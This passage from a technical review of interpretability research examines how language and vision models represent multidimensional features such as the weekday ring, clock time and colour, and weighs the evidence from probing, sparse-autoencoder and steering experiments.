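SMDS can only choose among the shapes it is given. Modell's Manifold Probe instead learns the shape from the labelled activations. Let *z* be the value of the quantity for one item, such as the coordinates of a town, and *x* the activation. The first stage looks for a function *f*, weights *w* and a constant *b* that minimise the average of

( *f*(*z*) − *w*·*x* − *b* )².

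An ordinary probe fixes *f* in advance, for example as the longitude. Here *f* can be any smooth function with mean 0 and variance 1. Without the condition on the variance, *f* = 0 would fit perfectly. The search then repeats, with each new function uncorrelated with the earlier ones, to give a list of functions that a linear probe can recover from the activations. The second stage regresses the activations on each function *f*ₖ to find the direction *u*ₖ that encodes it. The estimated manifold is

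φ(*z*) = *u*₁ *f*₁(*z*) + *u*₂ *f*₂(*z*) + … + *u*ₐ *f*ₐ(*z*),

where *a* is the number of functions kept.

Modell applied the probe to 17,381 places in the United States and held out half of them for testing. The functions were built from smooth patches over a grid of latitude and longitude, with a penalty for sharp bends. A function that fits the training half by luck should have an *R*² near or below zero on the test half, so the test scores help determine how many functions to keep.

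The learned functions could also help determine whether two coordinates form one feature. If each function is the sum of a function of latitude and a function of longitude, the estimated code is additive. A function that can't be written as such a sum, such as one that is high only in the north-east, is evidence of an interaction.

The probe assumes that the quantity is independent of everything else in the activation, which is often false. Songs from the 1950s and the 1990s differ in genre as well as year, so the average activation for a year also includes the model's representation of that year's typical genre. The probe's estimate for the year would then include the effect of genre. More data wouldn't correct this error, but repeating the analysis within one genre might. The method also needs many items relative to the size of the activations. Modell estimates that the largest current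 models might require tens of thousands of items, and suggests reducing the activations with PCA first when fewer are available.

### Grouping the entries of a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring without using labels. Each entry in an SAE has a decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the rebuilt activation. They grouped entries whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the results with PCA and the separability and mixture indices.

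This approach assumes that the entries for one manifold point in similar directions. But two entries that span the plane of a ring may be perpendicular, and entries for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped entries by when they are active. Let *s*ᵢ be +1 if entry *i* is active on a token and −1 if it isn't. They fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to these values:

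*p*(*s*) ∝ exp( Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ )

The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often entry *i* is active overall. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly entries *i* and *j* depend on each other, given the state of every other entry. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. An algorithm then collects entries with strong couplings of either sign into groups, and PCA shows whether each group has only a few dominant dimensions.

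Negative couplings count because an SAE can divide up a manifold in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | Number of entries for one manifold | Activity at each point on it | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the embedding dimension | All of the entries | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few, each with its own region | Mostly negative |
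| Dilution | Many more | Several, in overlapping sets | Mixed |

With capture, a couple of entries would span the plane of a weekday ring and vary smoothly around the ring. With shattering, each day might have its own entry. With dilution, Tuesday might activate separate entries for Tuesdays, the early part of the week and working days.

To study these regimes, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori, flat discs and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each synthetic activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained SAEs with 512 entries, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once, and measured how much of each manifold they could rebuild using about as many entries as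 its embedding dimension.

Capture was best with about four active entries; fewer led to shattering and more led to dilution. Even the best setting must have been a compromise, because four of these manifolds together occupy about ten dimensions on average, which four active entries can't span. The Ising groups matched the true manifolds well even outside the capture regime.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a manifold required many more entries than its embedding dimension. The Ising method still recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues regard such grouping as a workaround because an entry that responds to several concepts blurs the pattern of activity.

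They also compared five ways of measuring similarity, using the top three entries for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the sets clearly, while decoder similarity did not. A much simpler measure, the probability that one entry is active when another is, did about as well as the Ising couplings. With only nine entries, it is hard to tell whether the more elaborate Ising model is worth using.

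Grouping by activity is also a poor way to decide whether two quantities form one feature. If texts often mention an hour and a day together, the entries for hours and days will be active together even if the model adds two unrelated codes. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, saw a related problem when they made some concepts occur together in synthetic data. The average *R*² of the recovered shapes fell from 0.60 to 0.41 with one grouping method, but only from 0.65 to 0.59 with another based on partial correlations, which discount indirect links much as Ising couplings do.

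Manifolds may also affect what an SAE learns as it grows. A larger SAE can reduce its error by adding entries for rare features or by dividing common manifolds more finely. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that using *n* entries for a feature leaves an error proportional to *n*^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of entries, *N*. If β is smaller than α, the SAE would minimise its error by continuing to divide the common manifolds, and the number of features found grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, an SAE with 16 times as many entries would find only 8 times as many features.

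In that second regime, an SAE could have far more entries than features it has found, so a long list of entries would be a misleading inventory of the model's features. It isn't yet clear whether SAEs trained on real models are in this regime.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Another option is to train the dictionary on multidimensional features from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each single direction with a block of *b* directions. They assume that an activation is a sum of contributions from a few blocks, plus noise:

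*x* = Σ *z*g*D*g + ε

*D*g contains the directions of block *g*, and *z*g gives a position within that block. In the simplest version, a linear encoder calculates a position in every block, the method keeps the *k* blocks whose positions are farthest from zero, and training minimises the error of the rebuilt activation. Only a few blocks are active at once, but the position within an active block can vary freely along all its directions, so one block can hold a whole ring.

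Apart from its use of single directions, an ordinary SAE is limited because its entries usually have only positive strengths. Two entries can therefore cover a wedge of a plane but not the whole plane, and a ring around zero needs at least three entries. Block-sparse featurizers allow negative values, so two directions are enough.

The three versions that Fel and colleagues tested on synthetic sums of known shapes rebuilt each shape from its best-matching block with an *R*² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an SAE. Jerpelea and Ananthram used 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes, and gave the featurizer 256 three-dimensional blocks. Its average *R*² was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters, and it didn't fall when they made concepts occur together.

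Some manifolds were still split between two blocks. The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape, so each block alone would look like a different, simpler feature. Which manifolds split depended on the random seed. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent splitting, even with exactly one block per feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced it by making overlapping blocks compete during training, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. The opposite error also occurred, with one block capturing up to three straight-line features.

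These errors complicate the most direct estimate so far of how many dimensions features have. Fel, Kowal and Byun made this estimate in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* for DINOv3, a vision model that computes an activation for each patch of an image. They gave each block in their featurizer 16 dimensions and measured its stable rank, a count of effective dimensions in which weaker directions count for less. The stable rank rarely exceeded 4, and they described most concepts as two- to four-dimensional based on the average over 32,000 concepts.

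Stable rank is usually the total variation divided by the variation along the strongest direction. A ring and a disc centred at zero both have a stable rank of 2, although their intrinsic dimensions differ, so the measure is closer to embedding dimension than to intrinsic dimension. It can still fall below the embedding dimension, as with an oval disc twice as long as it is wide, which has a stable rank of only 1.25. Merging several features into one block can inflate stable rank, because three equally strong and perpendicular one-dimensional features together have a stable rank of 3. Splitting a feature across blocks lowers it, and Jerpelea and Ananthram report that most features in their own featurizers for the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP were spread over several blocks.

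Still, a block with 16 available dimensions could have absorbed many unrelated features, and the low counts suggest that this was uncommon. The result is good evidence that single directions describe DINOv3 poorly, but much weaker evidence about language models. Fel and colleagues limit the claim to vision models, relate the small number of dimensions to the three-dimensional scenes in images, and think block-sparsity is unlikely to suit every domain. There is no equally obvious reason for text to produce features with two to four dimensions.

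### PCA arches

PCA can make one quantity look like two. Suppose a model represents temperature on a scale *t* from 0 to 1, and that the similarity between two activations fades smoothly as the temperatures move apart. The first two principal components are then roughly cos π*t* and cos 2π*t*, up to scale. Since

cos 2π*t* = 2 cos² π*t* − 1,

plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The first component runs from cold to hot, and the second is high at both ends and low in the middle. It would be easy to interpret the second as a separate feature for extreme temperatures. The bend is real, because the activations do lie on a curve, but temperature alone determines every position on it.

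To test whether a structure is two-dimensional, researchers can check whether the second component varies when the first is fixed. If a smooth function of the first component predicts the second almost perfectly, there is only one coordinate. With two labels, researchers can hold the first constant and check whether changing the second moves the activations consistently.

The same effect can hide a real second coordinate. Suppose the activations for two quantities form a sheet more than twice as long as it is wide, and similarity fades equally quickly in both directions. The second component will then tend to show the arch along the sheet's length, and the width will appear only in the third component or later. A researcher who plots only the first two components would see a curve and miss the surface, so it helps to compare the labels with several later components too.

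### Structure from the template

A prompt template can also create the structure that the analysis finds. If prompts differ only in the day and hour, those two labels are almost the only things that can vary, so PCA will show them even if the model barely represents them in ordinary text. Tiblias and colleagues measured the similarity of prompts in several datasets, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Engels and colleagues' prompts for weekdays and months averaged about 0.96, while Tiblias and colleagues' own prompts averaged between 0.80 and 0.85.

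Using all 168 combinations of day and hour equally often also makes the two variables independent by design, so a claim about separability must be based on activations from natural text.

Prompts that state the coordinates can also mislead. If they contain latitudes and longitudes, the resulting map may show only that the model represents numbers in order. Tiblias and colleagues found that models seemed to compress long durations logarithmically, but they acknowledge that their labels, which run from days to years, were logarithmically spaced. The apparent compression could therefore come from the dataset.

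The main control is to change the prompts while keeping the quantity the same. A researcher can reverse the order of the two labels, use unrelated sentences, or imply the value instead of stating it. Tiblias and colleagues implied years with phrases such as "the day Pius X became Pope", and a city's name can similarly replace its coordinates. If the model really uses a surface for a quantity, the surface should keep roughly the same shape across these prompts, and a map fitted to one set of prompts should predict positions in the others.

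The choice of token also matters, because a negative result at one token may mean only that the information is at another. When Tiblias and colleagues used times such as 19:37, the last token contained only the minutes. They suspect this is why adding noise there had little effect on the answers, since the hour was usually enough to answer the question.

### Maps that fit by chance

Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights for each output, far more than the 168 averages in a table of days and hours. As long as the averages contain a little noise, some choice of weights will fit any labels exactly, so the probe could arrange the 168 points as a torus, a map of France or any other shape.

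Even a large dataset doesn't remove the problem. With random labels, an ordinary regression has an expected training *R*² of about *p*/(*n* − 1), where *p* is the number of weights and *n* the number of items. With 4,096 weights and half of Modell's American places (about 8,690), such a regression would appear to explain 47% of the variation in random coordinates. Tiblias and colleagues had even less data for SMDS, using at most 500 activations per task from models whose activations have more than 2,000 numbers.

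A penalty on large weights reduces this overfitting, but the main checks are held-out items and shuffled labels. On held-out items, a map that fitted by chance should do no better than always predicting the average position. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and shape, shows how high a score the search can reach by chance.

Held-out items must also be different enough from the training items. Suppose a model represents only which country a city is in. A probe could learn an average position for each country and then place new cities from the same countries well enough to produce a recognisable world map. Holding out entire countries would be a much harder test. For day and hour, an equivalent test is to leave out a block of neighbouring combinations, such as every afternoon hour from Friday to Sunday, and predict their average activations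 by adding day and hour terms estimated from the remaining combinations. If the prediction errors are larger than the variation between repeated sets of prompts, the representation isn't additive in that block.

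## Does a language model combine the day of the week and the hour of the day on one surface?

A model could represent "9 a.m. on Tuesday" as one position in the week, or as a separate day and hour. In the most direct experiment, the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B formed a ring, while clock time varied mostly in directions outside that ring. This makes it unlikely that the model represents the week as a single loop of hours. It is less clear whether the representations of day and hour simply add together or interact.

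### Three arrangements

One possibility is a loop that runs through all 168 hours of the week, with an intrinsic dimension of 1. A full day would cover about 51° of the loop, and a 12-hour shift would turn the representation by about 26°.

Alternatively, the model could use an additive code, with a ring for the weekday and a separate code for clock time. Clock time could run along an axis from early to late, which would give a cylinder with midnight and 11 p.m. at opposite ends. It could also run around its own ring, which would give a torus with those two hours next to each other.

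The day and hour could also interact on a joint surface. Going from morning to evening might move the activation differently on a Friday than on a Tuesday, because Friday evening is the start of the weekend.

| Arrangement | Effect of a 12-hour shift in the text | Effect of steering halfway to the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Loop of 168 hours | Turns the activation about 26° around the ring | Changes the hour by 12 |
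| Additive code | Adds the same vector on every day | Leaves the hour unchanged |
| Joint surface with interaction | Adds a vector that differs between days | May change the hour, by an amount that depends on the day |

A loop can also imitate an additive code. Let *t* be the number of hours since the start of the week, and suppose the model places each hour at

(cos 2π*t*/168, sin 2π*t*/168, cos 2π*t*/24, sin 2π*t*/24).

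The first two coordinates complete a circle once a week, and the last two complete one once a day. The curve is still a single loop with one underlying variable, but it winds seven times around a torus, and clock time has its own plane. Finding separate directions for clock time therefore doesn't rule out a single loop. Researchers also have to check whether the weekday angle advances with the hour.

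### The weekday ring

The evidence for the weekday part is good. The interventions by Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the ring when they answer questions about days. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday sums right and Llama 3 8B got 29, well above guessing, so the interventions were acting on a real, though unreliable, ability.

Engels and colleagues found the ring by reducing the activations at the day's name to five principal components and training a linear probe to map these onto a circle. Moving the activation to another day's point on this circle usually changed the answer more than swapping all five components did. The comparison somewhat favours the ring, because they set everything outside the ring to its average. When they swapped the five components, they left everything else unchanged, so any other copy of the original day could still influence the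 answer.

They also tried the plane they had found by grouping sparse-autoencoder entries, a method that didn't use the weekday questions. They measured success as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means the model scored the new answer higher. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average was −2.58 with a probe trained on the questions and −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane. When they applied both at layer 6 without retraining, the probe had almost no effect (0.03), while the plane still gave −2.32. Neighbouring layers seem to share the plane, whereas the probe had partly fitted details of layer 8.

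All of this would be possible if the model represented the days as seven separate points. In the plots that Engels and colleagues made from autoencoder entries, the days formed seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with empty space between them. To look for intermediate positions, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Tuesday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the first two principal components of the plain weekday activations. "Very early" shifted each day towards the previous one, and "very late" shifted it towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

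We would expect these shifts if the model represented hours on a loop, but they are weak evidence that it does. Engels and colleagues plotted the shifts without testing whether the model uses them, and layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model. A projection onto the weekday plane also can't show how much the activation moves outside that plane.

### Clock times outside the ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, varied the day and the hour together. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." for 22 clock hours and seven days, and applied PCA to the activations at the day's name. This makes 154 combinations, although their appendix counts 210 prompts. The first component explained 19.5% of the variation and tracked clock time; 99% of its variation was between hours. The second and third components explained 13.5% and 11.5%,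 and contained the weekday ring.

Some of the figures that Gupta and colleagues give for this separation are less informative than they look. They report that 96% of the variation in the weekday plane is between days, but a pure loop of 168 hours would give 93.5%. They also report that 99.8% of the variation between the hourly averages lies outside the plane, and that the main clock-time axis is at 88° to it. If each average covers all seven days, any rotation around the ring cancels out, so a loop winding around a torus would give much the same figures.

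The angles within the plane are better evidence. Gupta and colleagues measured how far each clock time rotated the activation from the average position of its day. The largest rotation was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. On a loop, times near midnight should lie about 26° from the middle of the day, so the observed rotation was at most a quarter of that.

The small shifts matched the direction that Engels and colleagues had seen, with early times closer to the previous day and late times closer to the next. However, phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The consistent direction suggests that the model associates early and late times with the neighbouring days, but the size of the shifts alone is not evidence that the model encodes time.

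Gupta and colleagues ran a steering experiment to test whether the model uses the shifts. They used 12 sentence openings, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", each with all seven days, and calculated the average hour that the model predicted next. They counted 625 ways of writing a clock time, including "7pm" and "19:00". They then moved the activation at the day's name up to halfway along the ring towards a neighbouring day, at each layer from 2 to 28.

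On a loop, a move of half a day should change the predicted hour by 12 hours. The actual change was less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random change of the same size shifted the prediction by less than 0.03 hours.

For comparison, they subtracted the average activation for phrases with "early" from that for phrases with "late", and removed the part that pointed along the ring. Steering with the remaining vector, at the same strength as the moves along the ring, made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore uses information about time at the day's name, but this information isn't in the ring's angle. Together with the small rotations, this result is strong evidence against a loop of hours in Llama 3.1 8B.

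Clock time looks more like an axis than a ring. If the hours formed a circle in a plane of their own, a second clock component would account for as much variation as the first, about 19.5%, but the next two components are smaller and both belong to the weekday. The hours could still form a flattened ring or an arch. The axis may also partly reflect the numbers in the prompt, because a model could represent 9 and 10 in order without representing them as times of day.

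The results don't distinguish as well between an additive code and a joint surface. The first three components account for only 44.5% of the variation, and an interaction between 22 hours and seven days could be spread over as many as 126 dimensions. The interaction could therefore be large in total but barely visible in a plot of three components. Applying the additive test to the 154 averages would measure the interaction directly.

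The steering experiment doesn't settle this question either, because Gupta and colleagues calculated a separate late-minus-early vector for each day. A better test would apply Monday's vector on Friday. If it changed the predicted hour as much as Friday's own vector did, that would support an additive code.

### What lies between the days

Even if the model has no code for the hour, the gaps between days on the weekday ring could represent something else. But a ring can form simply because neighbouring days occur in similar text, so the shape alone doesn't show that the model uses the positions between, say, Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues looked for evidence that it does in three further experiments.

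Gupta and colleagues first measured how much small changes at different positions affect the model. This builds on earlier findings that the activations a model actually produces tend to lie on plateaus, where a small change has little effect on later layers. The researchers drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. They then took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the layer 2 activation at the day's name along this curve.

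They preferred these ordinary sentences to weekday sums because a sum forces the model to choose one of seven answers. The day names together had about 74% of the next-word probability at the end of a weekday sum, compared with 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

Equal steps along the curve hardly changed the output near a day but changed it a lot between days, so a plot of the total change looked like a staircase. Gupta and colleagues also calculated the Jacobian, which describes how each number in a later activation responds to a tiny change in each number of an earlier one. Its overall size had seven minima, one at each day. These low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring, so the paper calls them spokes.

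The following table shows how many times more sensitive the later activation was between the days than at them.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

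The staircase along the ring is therefore a large effect in Llama and Mistral, but the spokes are a much smaller effect. Overall sensitivity rises by only 12% between the days in Llama, and it barely rises in GPT-2 XL.

A staircase could also come from seven one-dimensional readouts of the kind described earlier, since the choice of day would jump halfway between two days even if the earlier activation varied continuously. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding the day names and measuring the change in the rest of the output. The seven peaks shrank but didn't disappear. This rules out the simplest explanation, that only the scores for the day names were jumping, but later layers could still sort the activation into one of seven days before using it.

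Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes the plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies positions that the model uses. They also say that the high sensitivity between the days might be specific to the curve they drew. Their curve could have missed any meaningful path from Tuesday to Wednesday that bent through other dimensions.

The gaps might instead represent uncertainty about the day. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. If the gaps represented uncertainty, an even split should have put the activation halfway between the two days' spokes. The activations stayed close to one of the two spokes and moved towards the centre. Their average radius was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence named one day firmly. Five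 other sets of wordings, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

If the weekday plane has two meaningful coordinates, they appear to be the day and how definitely the text specifies it, not the day and the hour. This fits the earlier description of a ring with an added dimension for magnitude. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart, because the spokes of neighbouring days are too close together to separate well. Gupta and colleagues took these activations from the full stop at the end of the sentence. They found that in ordinary web text the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size in the tokens after the weekday, so the full stop may not be the best place to look for intermediate positions.

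The remaining experiment used 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. The ring looked much less tidy with these excerpts. The activations for each day typically scattered around their average position by 0.65 times the ring's radius, enough to fill many of the gaps.

Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the whole ring of seven days without turning it much. Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters.

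This is effectively a test of additivity, with context in place of the hour. The vector for the context is the shift that all seven days share, and the remaining scatter is the interaction. About an eighth of the original squared scatter remained. Some contexts also made the ring larger or smaller, which is an interaction even though it leaves the angle unchanged. A clock time before the day's name is one kind of context, so these results make a mostly additive code for day and hour more plausible. But they cover only the weekday plane at layer 28 and don't measure interactions outside it.

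### Smooth steering in late layers

Five months earlier, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) had reported much smoother behaviour in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They also used Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth curve through seven averages and steered along it in 50 steps. As they steered from Tuesday to Friday, the model's probability moved steadily through Wednesday and Thursday. When they steered in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

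They compared the curve with the model's output probabilities, which also form a ring because the model gives some probability to the days next to its answer. Distances along the two rings had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the activations. Steering along the curve also kept the outputs closer to the model's normal outputs than steering along straight lines did, with a total deviation of 0.34 rather than 0.93 on their measure.

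This differs from Gupta and colleagues' staircase mostly because the two groups intervened at different layers and different points in the text. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, at the end of questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They had also averaged the activations by answer, so their curve represents the day the model is about to name. Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, at the day mentioned in the text, so their curve represents the day the model has just read.

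When Gupta and colleagues repeated both interventions on the same weekday questions, the change was stepwise at layer 2 and smooth at layer 28. Steering at the day's name produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the end of the question didn't work until layer 18 and reached 83% at layer 31. A small difference in position at an early layer can grow or shrink through the many computations that follow. At layer 28, few computations remain, so the activation translates almost directly into output probabilities.

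A smooth change in the late layers is therefore not evidence that the model encodes time. The point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the answer ring is where the model gives similar probabilities to both names, and it has no connection with midnight.

Wurgaft and colleagues also steered on surfaces with two coordinates, but the model had not learned these surfaces from ordinary text. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long list of words from a random walk across it. Predicting the next word requires inferring which words are neighbours. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet with the same layout as the grid.

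Moving along one coordinate of this sheet changed only the vertical position of the prediction, and moving along the other changed only the horizontal position. Steering in a straight line again made the prediction jump between distant squares. On both the grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder, distances along the sheet had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between the model's outputs. A bent sheet can therefore allow independent control of two coordinates without a flat, additive code.

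The same method could test whether a model combines the day and the hour on one surface. Researchers could fit a surface to the average activations for every combination of day and hour, move along its hour coordinate, and check whether the predicted hour changes while the predicted day stays the same. If this worked better than adding the same hour vector on every day, it would be evidence for a joint surface. Neither Wurgaft and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues report a surface that combines weekday and hour.

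### Adding days and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a method other than rotation to answer questions about time, even though it has the rings. If it represented the week as one loop and rotated around it, moving from Friday to Monday, or from 10 p.m. to 3 a.m., would be no harder than any other step.

They tested weekdays, months and 24-hour times separately, with questions such as what time it will be four hours after 13:00. Llama was much less accurate when the answer wrapped around to the start of the cycle. On weekdays, it got 95% right without wrapping and 65% with it, counting Monday as the first day. For hours, the figures were 100% and 61%. Some of the gap is due to longer intervals, which wrap more often and are harder in general, but if the model computes the answer by rotating around a circle, crossing the start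 of the cycle shouldn't affect its accuracy.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for where the model combines its two inputs. They used distributed alignment search, which searches for a small subspace where swapping activations between two prompts changes only one quantity. Just before the main computation in layer 18, at the last token of the question, they could swap the starting day or the interval separately with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, they could swap only the answer, but they couldn't reliably find a ring for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

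At layer 18, the model seems to be adding ordinary numbers. For the question "What month is six months after August?", it treats August as 8 and computes 14. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14. When they copied it from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from months to sums produced the predicted number in just over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too large, such as 114.

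This also helps explain the wrapping errors. For questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had done the addition but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to find the angle 2π*n*/*T* for a sum *n*. They recovered circles with *T* = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but none with *T* = 7, 12 or 24. The position on the *T* = 10 circle, for example, gives the last digit. Changing these angles in questions about days and hours moved the answers towards the intended values, but the researchers had to multiply the strength of the change by 10, which suggests that the model also relies on other information.

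They traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons they identified for weekdays and for hours were among these 28.

The weekday ring and the number circles are compatible because the model uses them at different points. The interventions by Engels and colleagues worked in early layers at the day's name, where the ring represents which day the text mentions. They lost their effect around layers 15 to 17. By layer 18, the model has copied the information to the end of the question in a form it can add. However, Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism they found may not exist outside Llama 3.1 8B.

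The shared neurons are further evidence against a loop of hours, since Wednesday and 03:00 would both enter the addition as 3. But Feucht and colleagues did not ask about the day and the hour together. A question such as "What day is it five hours after 10 p.m. on Tuesday?" would be a good test. On a loop, a rotation past midnight would change the day automatically. With separate additions, the model would have to move the day forward by one as an extra step, because 22 + 5 is more than 24.

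### Durations and calendar dates

The duration experiment by Tiblias and colleagues is similar to a test of day and hour because its prompts also combined two quantities, a starting date and a duration. The flat plane they fitted in Llama 3.2 3B also appeared in Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B, where the stress was about 0.075, compared with about 0.60 when they shuffled the labels.

They suggest that such a surface arises when a model gathers features from several places in the text and combines them. However, the fit was best at layer 2 in Qwen and Gemma, and a model can do little combining by then. The three models also answered only 26–32% of the duration questions correctly, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. The plane may well be present in the activations, but there is no sign that the models used it to solve the task.

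The shape is uncertain too. When Tiblias and colleagues analysed dates on their own, a circle fitted best in these models. In the joint analysis, they could use only straight-line distances, which put 1 January and 31 December at opposite ends. An obvious alternative to the plane is a cylinder, with the date running around it and the duration along it. The cylinder would also be an additive code.

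Calendar dates on their own are a closer match for the 168-hour loop, because a month and a day of the month give a coarse and a fine position in the year, just as a weekday and an hour do in the week. Peng and colleagues recovered a single loop of all 366 calendar dates from sparse-autoencoder features. Llama doesn't seem to arrange the hours of the week this way. On the date loop, 31 January is next to 1 February, whereas a code that kept the month and the day number apart would separate them by both month and day number.

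The result is suggestive but not a direct counterexample, because it comes from text-embedding models and Peng and colleagues chose the features by inspection. Such a selection could easily omit features that don't fit the loop, such as one that responds to the 31st of any month, even if the model also represented the day number separately. A fair comparison with the week would require including every feature that responds to either part of a date, then applying the same procedure to all 168 combinations of day and hour.

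## How do models represent hue, saturation and lightness?

Language and image models both seem to arrange colours around an axis from dark to light, with hue as the angle around it. The strongest evidence comes from an image generator, where moving activations within this arrangement recolours the picture as intended. The evidence from language models is weaker, because the prompt included the colour's coordinates in the experiments that show the shape most clearly, and the steering changed only hue. Neither shows that colour is a single feature, because three separate features for the amounts of red, green and blue would form nearly the same shape.

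### The colour solid

Screens make colours by mixing red, green and blue light. Let *R*, *G* and *B* be the three amounts, each between 0 and 1, and let *M* and *m* be the largest and smallest of them. The HSL system, named after hue, saturation and lightness, defines lightness and saturation as follows:

- *l* = (*M* + *m*)/2
- *s* = (*M* − *m*) / (1 − |2*l* − 1|)

Saturation is 0 for a grey and 1 for the most vivid colour possible at the same lightness. Hue is an angle *h*, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°, cyan at 180°, blue at 240° and magenta at 300°.

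A grey has equal amounts of red, green and blue, so it has no hue. Very close to grey, a tiny change in the mixture can change the hue completely. On the 0 to 255 scale that computers use, (129, 128, 128) has the hue of pure red and (128, 128, 129) has the hue of pure blue, although nobody could tell the two colours apart.

At a fixed lightness, colours therefore form a disc with grey at the centre. A circle times a line would instead give a band, with a whole ring of positions for the same grey. Lightness adds a third coordinate. The disc is widest halfway between black and white and shrinks to a point at either end, because very dark and very light colours can't differ much from each other. Placing each colour at

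( *s*(1 − |2*l* − 1|) cos *h*, *s*(1 − |2*l* − 1|) sin *h*, *l* )

gives a double cone, with black at one tip, white at the other and the greys along the axis. The distance from the axis simplifies to *M* − *m*. The solid cylinder that Modell suggested as a model of colour leaves out the narrowing, so it gives black a whole disc of positions.

### What happens at grey

The case for treating hue and saturation as one feature is that a disc represents greys and faint tints better than two separate features would. On a disc, the ring of hues shrinks as saturation falls. If a model instead stored hue as a point on a ring of constant size and saturation as a length along another direction, every grey would need a position on the ring despite having no hue, and a barely visible tint could move the activation right across it. This argument fits the earlier results that hue and saturation interact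 on a disc and that an evenly filled disc is irreducible.

Saturation might also be the magnitude of a hue feature, which would be absent for grey inputs. Hue and saturation would still belong to one feature, but the disc would just be a ring that can vary in strength, like the weekday ring.

The main objection is that two one-dimensional features can cover the same disc. Vision scientists describe human colour vision with two opponent axes, one from red to green and the other from blue to yellow, with grey at zero on both. If a model has one direction for each axis, every colour at a given lightness is a sum of two parts, and hue vanishes at grey because both parts are zero. The behaviour at grey is therefore evidence against pairing a hue ring of constant size with a saturation line, but not against every pair of one-dimensional features.

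In its simplest form, the opponent account predicts that red and green lie 180° apart, whereas HSL puts them 120° apart. It also predicts that later layers read the red–green and blue–yellow axes more often than other lines through grey, such as the one from orange to azure.

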